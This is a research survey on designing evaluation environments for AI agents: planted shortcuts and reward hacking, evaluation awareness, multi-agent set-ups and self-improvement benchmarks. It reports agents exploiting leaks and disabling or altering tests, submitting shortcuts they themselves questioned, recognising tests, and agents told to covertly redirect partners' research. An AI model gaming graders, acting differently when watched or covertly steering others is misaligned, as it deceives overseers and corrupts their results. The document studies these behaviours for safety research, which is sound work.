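Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on every task with 100, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. They used two prompts, with ten repetitions each, for 180 planned runs per agent. They asked only for the best score in one prompt, and in the other they added a rule against relying on leaks, duplicates, overlapping sources or similar shortcuts.

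Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged each run from its final code, its actions and its scores on both tables. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, but on only 86.4% of those in the no-signal task. The overall rate of reward hacking was 59.5% according to a third judge from a different developer, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. People also labelled 31 runs, most of them difficult, and each of the original judges agreed with the human labels in 19 of the 25 clear cases.

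| Agent's model | Both prompts | Basic prompt | With rule against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

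Kimi's low rate is misleading because the agent recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%. The rate varied even more by task than by agent, with 82.5% for repeated sources, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for no signal.

The last column of the table is the most informative. Under the basic prompt, an agent that uses a customer's past values to predict the next one is doing what many real forecasting jobs require, and it hasn't been told that future customers will be new. The added rule explicitly mentions overlapping sources and duplicates, but the agents still used them in more than half of the runs. The rule made a large difference only for GPT-5.4.

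Even so, the judges were told to also count solutions that had picked up the shortcut through ordinary optimisation, so 54% is not a rate of deliberate cheating. In the 681 runs that both judges flagged, agents identified a specific shortcut or questioned the method in their notes in 59% of cases, and explicitly questioned its validity in 17%. Among matched pairs of runs in which an agent took the shortcut under both prompts, the rule raised the rate of explicitly questioning validity from 10% to 27%, so agents described the shortcut more critically but still submitted it.

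Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it. In an earlier pilot on a different task, an instruction to log experiments had apparently eliminated cheating, from two of three runs to none of three. In BaitBench, among runs with at least one logged experiment, the cheating rate was 55.6% without the assessment and 56.3% with it.

### What to log and when to save

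An agent can score well on intended behaviour for the wrong reason. One gridworld tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on its hidden measure. When Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the off-switch tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile, was shut down, and concluded that it must have picked the object up. Judged by its actions alone, the model would have seemed to accept interruption.

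Logs of the actions matter just as much, because two models with high hacking rates may be hacking in different ways. In Countdown-Code, one model always disabled the test, while another changed the puzzle to fit an answer it could compute. A safeguard on the test file alone would stop only the first model. For training experiments, the log should also cover the whole run, so researchers can see when the behaviour began. *SimHack* (2026) describes step-by-step records of training with two types of loophole. One set covers 31 combinations of training settings, and the other has 20 runs, with ten seeds per model and up to 400 steps per run.

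Saving an episode's state lets a researcher rerun an agent's decision from the same point. For example, if an agent has worked for an hour and is about to choose between a slow, honest method and a shortcut, the researcher can save that state and continue from it twenty times with a supervisor present and twenty times without. All forty runs share the same history, so any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the supervisor. The runs can also be analysed as matched comparisons, which usually require fewer runs.

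The saved state must include everything that affects the rest of the episode: the conversation, files, databases, running programs and random-number generators. If the conversation is restored but the files are not, the agent will find that its earlier work is missing, which is a strong hint that it is in a simulation.

Rewinding a conversation also makes it harder to count how often a model suspects a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and computer systems that another model deals with. The evaluating model can rewind the conversation and try a different approach, often because the tested model has refused or has said that it may be in a test. If the tested model mentions a test in the first two branches of an episode but not in the third, the score is 0 for the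 last branch, 1 for "any branch" and 0.67 for the average over branches. Souly and colleagues record all three scores. The last branch alone tends to understate suspicion, because the evaluating model rewinds when it notices that the tested model is suspicious.

### Realism as a setting

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It particularly threatens alignment experiments because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will still get a good result. Souly and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore varied and measured realism. They distinguished suspicion caused by the environment, such as implausible tool results, from suspicion caused by the task, such as an unusually sensitive request.

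To separate the two, they started with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. They summarised those jobs and reran them in a simulated environment that closely imitated Claude Code. They also used the simulation for invented scenarios in which a model helps with AI safety research and has an opportunity to sabotage it. Three Claude models then compared pairs of transcripts and judged which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

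| Transcripts compared with real use | Task | Environment | Could the models tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real jobs, run again | Real | Simulated | Barely: 62% correct at best, and most models did worse than guessing |
| Sabotage scenarios | Invented | Simulated | Yes, all of them |

The simulated environment contained few clues, so the sabotage tasks themselves were probably the main one. The comparison is flawed because differences in writing style may have affected the answers. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced itself.

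Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the Claude models or GPT-5. An automated judge flagged a few cases, and every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The evidence is weaker because the models could recognise the scenarios as tests. A task that makes models suspicious weakens the evidence less if it would look equally suspicious in real use, but no one can check this for jobs that models do not yet do.

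The scenarios also had separate settings for the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model would be working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone. Changing the purpose of the research had a large effect on how often models refused to help, but removing the replacement threat had no overall effect. The evaluating model needed its own control because, when instructed to look for misalignment, it sometimes turned a harmless task into a dubious one. For example, it changed a project on mathematical ability into one on doing students' homework.

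### Why measures of evaluation awareness disagree

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in at least three ways: by counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted, by asking it directly, and by looking for a signal in its internal activations. The UK study used the first two. Without reasoning enabled, the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. But when asked directly, Opus was at least as good as Sonnet at recognising the evaluations, so a model can evidently recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning, so its rate can't be compared with the others.

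Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal signal with what models write. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announces a real user and the other an evaluator, and averaged the difference in a model's activations between the two. This average gives a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's position along it serves as a score. In all six open-weight models tested, the score from the best layer separated evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the score correctly ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

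The models rarely put this into words. When each model replied three times to 1,000 evaluation prompts, a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The correlation between the internal score and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction.

The disagreement is partly arithmetical. If only 5% of replies mention a test, the rank correlation would be only about 0.38 even if the internal score ranked all of those replies at the top. The internal score may also be picking up differences in topic and style rather than awareness, because the evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats. The UK study, by contrast, reran the same jobs. The internal signal is still relevant to what models write. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations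 of Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models towards the evaluation side, those models mentioned tests more often. A study that reports "low evaluation awareness" should therefore state which measure it used.

No amount of testing removes the problem entirely. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this argument. Let θ and θ′ be two descriptions of how an agent behaves in all situations, and let *D* be any record that a test could produce. If both agents produce every record with the same probability, so that *P*θ(*D*) = *P*θ′(*D*) for every *D*, the test cannot distinguish them, however often it is repeated. In the absent-supervisor world, an agent that always takes the long route and one that takes it only under supervision produce identical records if every test episode has a supervisor. Tests still give evidence about behaviour under the tested conditions. To extend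 that evidence to other conditions, researchers need either reason to think that the agent cannot distinguish those conditions from the tested ones, or information from inside the model.

Santos-Grueiro's *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes training models to discard cues about whether they are being tested. This reduced test-dependent misbehaviour in three constructed cases without a measurable loss of usefulness, but the effect varied between models, and stronger training sometimes let the misbehaviour return.

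### Are planted temptations too artificial?

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) lets a model edit the tests that grade it, arguing that this makes reward hacking visible enough to study. Critics can fairly object that few companies would give a coding agent that access. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim that its set-up represents production systems.

When an environment's author plants a shortcut, they know where it is and what an honest result looks like, and can count every use of it. Unplanned shortcuts are harder to study. When a model's score rises in a realistic task, researchers often cannot tell whether its work improved or it found a flaw in the grading, and they don't know how many such flaws they missed.

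This reply justifies using planted shortcuts to compare models, training methods and detectors, but not treating the rates as forecasts. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents on autoresearch, an existing project in which an agent tunes the training of a small language model. None clearly cheated, even when pressured to succeed or given unattainable targets. The pilot was small, but the contrast with 57% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task.

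Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat in Countdown-Code also cheated on standard programming problems they had not trained on, which is some evidence that the behaviour carries over to other tasks. A group that wants to know how often agents cheat in practice can use planted shortcuts to measure how many cases its detector misses, and then run the detector on records of real work. The detector may miss a larger share of cases there, since real shortcuts are more varied than planted ones.

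## Setting up an environment with several agents

When several agents share an environment, the researcher has to decide who they are, what each one sees, whom it can write to, what they share and who moves first. An agent that works alone has none of these settings. Most software has a default for each, so a researcher can easily run an experiment without choosing them.

### Settings that exist only with several agents

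*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI programmers with a single AI programmer to see whether the teams were as careful about safety. The study's software, magelab, reads each agent's model, role, tools, contacts and first task from one file, so other researchers can load the same team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) had each agent serve a different person while all the agents shared one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table shows the settings of one environment from each study.

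| Setting | Programming team (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Shared budget (Paliskara and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Number and identity | One manager and eight coders, all the same model | 4 to 16 agents, one per researcher |
| What each agent sees | Its own conversation and a shared folder | Its own user's request, notes on that user's jobs, and a dashboard of everyone's jobs |
| Messages | None; the manager hands out subtasks with instructions | Any agent to any other, or none |
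| Resources | The shared folder | One token budget, too small for all the jobs |
| Goals | One task for the whole team | One goal per user and no common goal |
| Order of moves | All agents run at the same time | One agent at a time |

Agents may still be able to communicate without a message tool. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic environment, agents try to book urgent patients into a full calendar, and even "silent" teams share patient notes. With Claude Opus 5, silent teams succeeded for 81.0% of urgent patients, compared with 69.5% for teams with messages. In the shared-budget environment, which has no shared notes, silent teams reached 7% of the best possible score, compared with 30% for teams with messages. A specification should therefore list every channel between agents, including files, notes and dashboards.

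### Turn by turn or all at once

PettingZoo (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) is a library that extends Gym's reset-and-step commands to several agents. It has two interfaces. In the turn-by-turn form, the program selects the next agent, shows it the current state of the world and carries out its action before moving on. In the parallel form, all agents receive their observations together, and the program accepts all their actions in one step. Terry and colleagues proved that any game in one form has an equivalent in the other. But most code still processes "simultaneous" actions one after another, so one agent's action comes first even when the interface hides the order.

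An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two agents draw on a stock of 10 units. Agent A earns 6 points if it gets 6 units and nothing if it gets fewer. Agent B can use up to 8 units and earns 1 point for each. A asks for 6 units if it sees at least 6. B asks for 8, or for whatever is left if it sees fewer.

| Rule | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn, A first | 6 | 4 | 10 |
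| Turn by turn, B first | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Simultaneous; the program processes A's request first and refuses any request larger than the remaining stock | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Simultaneous; the program divides the stock in proportion to the requests | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Both agents follow the same policy in every row, but A wins under two of the rules and B under the other two. In the third row, B gets nothing because it asked for 8 units when it saw 10, and only 4 were left by the time the program reached its request. Terry and colleagues call this type of fault a race condition.

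In the game *Cleanup*, agents clean a river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. A public version had a bug, unnoticed for years, that made the outcome depend on the agents' labels. If one agent's beam cleared the near tile first, the other agent's beam could reach the far one. With the same positions and actions but the labels swapped, the far tile stayed dirty.

The order of events can also add noise to the reward. In *Pursuit*, eight agents try to surround moving targets. The program originally let the targets move once more before it checked whether the agents had caught them. When Terry and colleagues removed this random part of the reward, one learning algorithm earned 22% more on average over four training runs, and another 16% more.

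If the order of moves is not part of the research question, an environment can reshuffle it every round or use each order equally often. In the example above, running both turn-by-turn orders gives A an average of 3 points and B an average of 6. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares language models in ten board games, balances the seats in this way, with each participant playing each game 12 times. Reporting the score for each order is still useful, because the averages do not show that A's score depends entirely on going first.

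### What to log for a replay

A replay feeds the recorded actions back to the environment in their original order, without calling the models, and should end in the same state. Calling the models again starts a new run, which may go differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small variations in one agent's output cascade through the rest of the interaction, which makes multi-agent results harder to reproduce. For the same reason, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) argues that games against opponents need more repeats than question-answering tests, where about five are often enough to stabilise an estimate.

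The order of events can be hard to reproduce. Paliskara and colleagues scheduled agents differently across their four environments. In the shared-budget and clinic environments, one agent acts at a time on a simulated clock. In the "merge queue", where agents try to get code changes accepted before a deadline, each agent has one turn per round, in an order that changes every round. In the fourth, personal assistants arranging a group meal or trip all run at once in real time. A slow reply from a model's provider can then change which assistant places the order, and setting a seed won't reproduce the delay.

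Researchers also can't tell from a message's send time whether the recipient had it in context when it acted. In the personal-assistant environment, one user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A message reaches an agent only after its current turn ends, so the agent may place the order before seeing the request. When the order was placed, the request had been sent to the ordering agent in 94–99% of completed episodes, depending on the model, but was in that agent's context in only 47–67%. Agents that had the request in context followed it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that didn't.

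Paliskara and colleagues tested whether timing was the cause by rerunning failed episodes with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agent honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns with no change. The rate for unchanged reruns is a good reason not to draw conclusions from a single failed episode.

A log that supports both a replay and this type of analysis should contain:

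- the order in which the agents acted, with the simulated or real time of each action;
- what each agent had in its context when it acted, and when each message left the sender, arrived and entered the recipient's context;
- every conflict between actions, the rule that settled it and any random draw;
- the exact model, prompt, tools and harness of every agent;
- every failure, such as an empty reply or a provider error.

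Failures can look like decisions, so the log should record them. In the clinic, the harness retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the 120 silent-team episodes with GPT-5.6-terra, and 75 calls to retired agents went unanswered. Without a record of the retirements, a reader might conclude that the agents had chosen to ignore those patients.

### A score depends on the partners

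When agents' interests partly conflict, an agent's score can't be interpreted without knowing which agents it played with. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests language models in social dilemmas, therefore measures each model only relative to a population of others.

The choice of partner can reverse a result. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an environment where two agents negotiate a meeting time and one is told to persuade the other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the partner, this instruction made the persuader's outcome worse in five of six pairings. Sonnet often offered a compromise, the persuader turned it down, and the negotiation ended without a meeting. With the other two partners, the instruction improved the persuader's outcome in seven of twelve pairings.

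The original method for dealing with this problem is Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built for agents that learn games on a grid. It separates the "substrate", meaning the map, objects and rules, from the agents. The agents under test are the *focal population*. Their partners are the *background population*, which the focal agents never meet in training, although they can practise in the substrate as much as their developers like. A substrate combined with a background population makes one test scenario. The score is the average reward of the focal players:

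score = (1/*m*) Σ *c*ᵢ E[*R*ᵢ]

Here *R*ᵢ is the total reward of player *i*, E is the expected value, *c*ᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and *m* is the number of focal players. The formula leaves out the background players' rewards, but Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting them separately because they show whether the focal players succeed at others' expense.

Leibo and colleagues explain their types of scenario by analogy with self-driving cars, whose manufacturer does not know whether they will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In "visitor" mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with the others' habits. In "resident" mode, they are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar players are present. In a third mode, all the players are copies of one agent, which shows what would happen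 if everyone behaved like it.

The first version had more than 80 scenarios in 21 substrates. In two coordination games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximise their own. But with unfamiliar partners, the group-reward agents' scores fell closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and uncooperative partners could exploit them.

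Later work kept the basic idea and changed several parts:

- **Roles.** Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, added games in which players have different abilities or information. They also expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.
- **Language.** Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a contest that applied the method to language-model agents. The final round used held-out situations as well as unfamiliar partners. Participants submitted only the code around the language model, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one.
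- **Frozen opponents.** *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) deals with opponents that keep learning. It compares the old and new versions of an agent against the same saved copy of the opponents, with the same environment seed.
- **Opponents' errors.** *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams. In its six-player deception game, a few models made so many invalid moves that the ranking partly measured who survived other players' mistakes.

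A group that builds its own environment can apply the same principles on a small scale. It needs one set of partners for development and another that developers do not see until the final test, and it should give both sets version numbers. Before using a partner, the group should check that the partner rarely makes invalid moves. When the group publishes a score, it should name the partner set and the version of the environment.

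### Three recent experiments as models

| Study | Comparison | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One agent or a team of nine; five Claude models | About 30 per model and condition | In a medical task, teams caught fewer sepsis cases: 59 percentage points fewer with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6 |
| Paliskara and colleagues | One agent serving all users, or one agent per user; up to five models and 77 scenarios | Usually 20 per scenario and condition | With Opus 5 and a shared budget, the single agent reached 64% of the best possible score and teams with messages 30% |
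| Smith and colleagues, *Inter-Agent Influence* (research setting only) | A research agent with or without a hidden instruction to redirect its partner; 23 pairs of models | Target per pair: 102 with the instruction, 51 without | The partner changed direction 21 percentage points more often |

In Srinivasan and colleagues' medical task, agents build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can meet both targets on the data provided, so the agents have to choose between safety and cost. The gap between teams and single agents was not consistent across tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

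Their controls are worth copying. Several of the remedies they tested mention safety in the team's instructions, which might make any agent more careful, so they also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder authorized to fix problems anywhere in the project.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves the safety of the whole system to the others. When they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank by 84% in the sepsis task but only 16% in the recommender task. These behaviours were observed rather than assigned at random, so even the sepsis result does not prove that they caused the gap.

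The team also differs from the single agent in several ways at once, since it has more members, divides the work into modules and does not let coders write to each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that the results of such comparisons may reflect the coordination protocol, the role prompts or the extra computing rather than collaboration. A useful additional control would be a single agent that works through the same eight modules in turn.

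*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of grouping more cleanly. It adds a random number to each agent's prompt in 24 groups of nine. In one condition, all nine agents in a group get the same number, and in another, each gets a different number. Both conditions use the same 216 prompts, so they differ only in how the prompts are grouped.

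Paliskara and colleagues can calculate the best possible result for the shared budget, which makes scores comparable across scenarios of different difficulty. But the score is the total value of completed jobs, and no agent in the ordinary teams was told to maximise that. Part of the teams' shortfall may therefore come from agents favouring one user rather than from poor coordination. With a leader told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent, which was told only to do its best for everyone. The comparison would be fairer if the single agent were also told to rank jobs by value.

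Losing episodes to errors can also bias comparisons between teams. For Opus 5 with a shared budget, Paliskara and colleagues excluded 101 of 500 episodes of teams with messages because of provider errors, but only 16 of 500 episodes of silent teams. If errors are more common in long, busy episodes, the remaining episodes are not a fair sample. Any study that compares teams of different sizes should report exclusions separately for each condition.

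*Inter-Agent Influence* includes a research setting in which two agents study how to train a strong model with a weaker model's labels. They share a forum, a leaderboard and files, for at most 16 turns. A language model reads the partner's session and the forum, then scores how far the partner's research moved in the direction the other agent wanted. The effect was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 pairs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect a copy of itself, the rate of changes in direction rose by more than 62 points. The agents were told to redirect their partners, so the study measures their ability to do so, not how often they would do it unprompted. It also doesn't measure how much useful research was lost when the direction changed.

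In a setting like this, having the agents work in alternating sessions makes it easy to record what each had read before it posted. Caching the score of every experiment, and returning it whenever an agent submits the same experiment again, ensures that both conditions get the same score for the same work and avoids training the same model twice. The cache has to be keyed to the exact code, data and settings, or an agent may receive the score of a slightly different experiment.

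### The cost of realism and the choice of partners

Realistic environments with many agents take a lot of compute and time to run. Running all 74 scenarios in three of Paliskara and colleagues' environments once, with a team of Opus 5 agents that can send messages, requires processing about 3.4 billion tokens. Running all the team and single-agent versions one after another takes about 370 hours.

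Simulating part of the world saves money but can make an environment depend on a particular model. The merge-queue environment uses real code repositories and tests. In the shared-budget environment, a program simulates the files and tools, and Claude Opus 5 answers any tool call that the program cannot. Another group would need the same model to reproduce that environment, even if the group were testing different agents.

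Partners that run on a commercial model have the same weakness, because the provider can change or withdraw the model. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, the research setting used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other four environments used Opus 4.6, because each was the current version when those experiments ran. A difference in Opus's results between the research setting and the others could therefore come from the model version or the environment.

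Open-weight models avoid this problem because a group can keep a copy. *MINDGAMES* includes a frozen set of partners from its division for open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and a fixed tournament schedule that anyone can run offline. However, once new agents beat all the frozen partners, the tournament can no longer distinguish between those agents. Small models from 2025 may also poorly represent the partners an agent would meet today.

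A practical compromise is to keep a small frozen set of partners for comparisons over time and add a second set of current models, which gets a new version number whenever it changes. Running a few agents against both the old and the new set shows how much of a change in scores comes from the partners. This has to happen while the old partners are still available, because once a provider withdraws a model, researchers can replay and rescore its logged episodes but can't run new agents against it.

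## Setting up an environment in which AI systems improve AI systems

In the environments described so far, an agent's work is over once the verifier has scored its episode. An agent that does AI research produces another AI system, and the environment has to score that system too. One attempt can include dozens of training runs and last for days, so the environment also has to keep track of money, computing time and access rights.

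### Defining the task

In RSIGym, a research agent tries to improve a target system, and Meng and colleagues write this task as

(*M*\*, *h*\*) = π(*M*₀, *h*₀, *E*; *P*, *B*)

The agent starts with a model *M*₀ and a harness *h*₀. *E* is the evaluation protocol, *P* the set of permitted changes and *B* the budget. Here π stands for the whole research process, including the choice of which candidate to submit. The agent submits a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and an archive of harness code, and the platform evaluates the pair once, with settings fixed in advance. The result is the difference between the two scores:

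Δ = Eval(*M*\*, *h*\*) − Eval(*M*₀, *h*₀)

This definition covers improving a target once. The research agent stays the same, and the improved target doesn't have to do any research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a stricter concept, "recursive gain", in which the successor that a system helps to build must itself be a better improver, achieving a similar gain with less effort or a bigger gain with the same resources. By this criterion, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems.

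Measuring recursive gain also requires comparing the original agent with its successor from the same starting point. In a made-up example, each agent receives $500 and a fresh copy of the same target. The original raises the target's score from 20% to 30%, and the successor raises it from 20% to 34%, so the successor is the better improver by 4 points. If the successor had instead started from 30% and reached 38%, we could not tell whether it was better at research, because the original might also have reached 38% with another $500.

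### Five services and one key

In RSIGym, the research agent works in a container that has no GPU and holds the agent's harness code, data and notes. The agent does everything else by sending requests to five services.

| Service | The agent sends | The agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data, settings and, if it likes, its own loss function | The training record and a checkpoint |
| Inference | A prompt for the target model or a checkpoint | A reply |
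| Rollout | A prompt for a stronger model | A reply to use as training data or as a judgement |
| Evaluation | A job description and, if it likes, its own harness | Scores for each task, with full logs |
| Sandbox | A request for a machine | An isolated machine for tests or data generation |

The evaluation service runs on Harbor. The training service uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Training and evaluation run in the background, so an agent can start several experiments at once and cancel the unpromising ones.

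All five services use a shared authorisation service, which issues one key per run and stores the run's permissions and remaining budget with that key. Each service checks the key before doing any work and records the cost afterwards. When the money runs out, the agent can't start anything else that costs money, and any training in progress stops. The agent can look up its balance at any time, so deciding how much to spend on data, training and evaluation is part of its research.

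The key's permissions define the experiment. A researcher can grant or withdraw a whole service, or leave it available but fix some of its settings. Meng and colleagues use this to create three tracks:

- **Data.** The agent may change only the training data. The training settings and harness stay fixed.
- **Harness.** The agent may change only the harness code. Its key gives no access to training or to stronger models.
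- **Joint.** The agent may change the data, the training settings and the harness. Only the base model stays fixed.

Removing internet access turns any of these into an offline experiment. The software is the same in every case, so differences between tracks cannot come from the platform.

A specification should also state which costs the budget covers. RSIGym's limit of $500 per run covers training, rollouts and use of the target model, but not the research agent's own inference, which Meng and colleagues paid for separately. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each research agent two allowances, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. One agent, Grok 4.7, used up the $300 with 698 GPU-hours left, so it might have produced a different model with a different split. *The RSI Tax* (2026) divides the cost of self-improvement into verifying candidates, exploring ideas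 and writing changes. It would be useful for any group to publish this breakdown alongside the total.

### Research decisions and set-up skill

Some earlier environments left the agent to build its own training setup. PostTrainBench, for example, supplies a GPU and internet access but no starter code or training data. An agent with good ideas about data can therefore fail because it cannot get the training software to run.

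RSI Arena, which also left the training code to its agents, shows how large this effect can be. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors before it wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. Kimi K3 spent 13 hours on set-up and memory errors, and one of its later jobs waited almost 31 hours for GPUs to become available. In RSIGym, every agent calls the same working training service, so a low score is more likely to result from poor choices of data, settings or harness.

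There is a good argument for making the engineering part of the agent's task. Human researchers have to get their software running too, and a study of whether AI systems could develop models without help should include that work. Ready-made services also limit what an agent can try. RSIGym's training service offers only LoRA, while four of the ten final models in RSI Arena came from agents that had trained all the weights.

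Agents that share services can still differ in other ways, such as the harness they run in. In RSIGym, the Claude and DeepSeek models ran in Claude Code, and the GPT models ran in Codex. Each GPT agent worked for a total of 9 to 12 hours over five research sessions, compared with 24 to 37 hours for each Claude agent, and every GPT agent stopped of its own accord. The GPT agents could have stopped early because of the model or because of the harness.

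### Calculating the RSI-Index

Meng and colleagues summarise a research agent's results in a single number, the RSI-Index. For each benchmark *b*, let *s*ᵇ₀ be the initial system's score and *s*ᵇ the submitted system's score, both between 0 and 1. The index is the average share of the remaining gap that the agent closed over *n* benchmarks:

RSI-Index = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵇ − *s*ᵇ₀) / (1 − *s*ᵇ₀)

A perfect final system scores 1, an unchanged one scores 0, and one that got worse scores below 0. The calculation for Claude Opus 5 in the Joint track is as follows.

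| Benchmark | Start | End | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 software bugs) | 0.1767 | 0.5033 | 0.3266 / 0.8233 = 0.397 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) | 0.1049 | 0.2697 | 0.1648 / 0.8951 = 0.184 |
| AIME (60 competition maths problems) | 0.3167 | 0.9778 | 0.6611 / 0.6833 = 0.968 |
| GPQA Diamond (100 science questions) | 0.5133 | 0.8333 | 0.3200 / 0.4867 = 0.657 |
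| SkillsBench (37 science, office and finance tasks) | 0.0165 | 0.2121 | 0.1956 / 0.9835 = 0.199 |

The five shares sum to 2.405 and average 0.481, or 0.4809 before rounding. AIME and GPQA account for about two thirds of the total, so an index near one half does not mean the agent closed half the gap on every benchmark. No agent closed more than a quarter of the gap on Terminal-Bench or SkillsBench.

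How much agents can improve a system depends heavily on its starting point. The Joint track started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions, in a minimal harness, so some of the gain came from making existing ability usable. For AIME and GPQA, the agents' harnesses had the model answer each question several times and combined the answers, which can raise the score without changing the weights.

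The formula also exaggerates small changes near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.50, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 counts as −1. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio, with a reference score in place of 1. In one of its games, a method's score fell from 1.105 to 1.080, and the ratio was −33.8%. RSIGym's initial scores were low enough to avoid this problem, but a group that starts from a stronger system should also publish the raw scores.

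### RSIGym's results

| Research agent | RSI-Index | Spent, out of $2,500 | Hours for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4809 | $1,910 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4528 | $2,084 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.4343 | $1,096 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.4093 | $1,343 | 19.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3321 | $862 | 17.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2079 | $162 | 16.0 |

Each agent ran once per benchmark, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. About 85% of the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 comes from SkillsBench, which has only 37 tasks. The final evaluation gives the target three attempts at each task, which reduces the noise in scoring one finished system but does not measure how much the system would differ if the agent repeated the research.

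Four runs with a doubled budget give some idea of that variation. With $1,000 available, Opus 5 spent $869 on Terminal-Bench instead of $440, and its system scored 0.06 lower. If this had been the main run, Opus 5's index would have been about 0.467. The other three runs scored higher than before, but GPT-6 Astra's two gains were only 7 extra successes in 300 attempts and 5 in 267. No run used its full budget, so the budget probably didn't limit these agents.

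Runs with only one track open suggest that the harness matters more than the data, at least for Opus 5. With only the training data open, its target gained 6 successes in 300 attempts on SWE-bench and lost 5 in 267 on Terminal-Bench. With only the harness open, scores rose by 0.167 on SWE-bench and 0.120 on Terminal-Bench. However, the harness runs used a different target, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, so these figures do not show how much of the Joint gain came from the harness. Opus 5 also improved an existing harness from DeepSeek, raising the Qwen model's Terminal-Bench score from 0.303 to 0.408. It did this mainly by making the harness continue after a cut-off reply and check the work before finishing.

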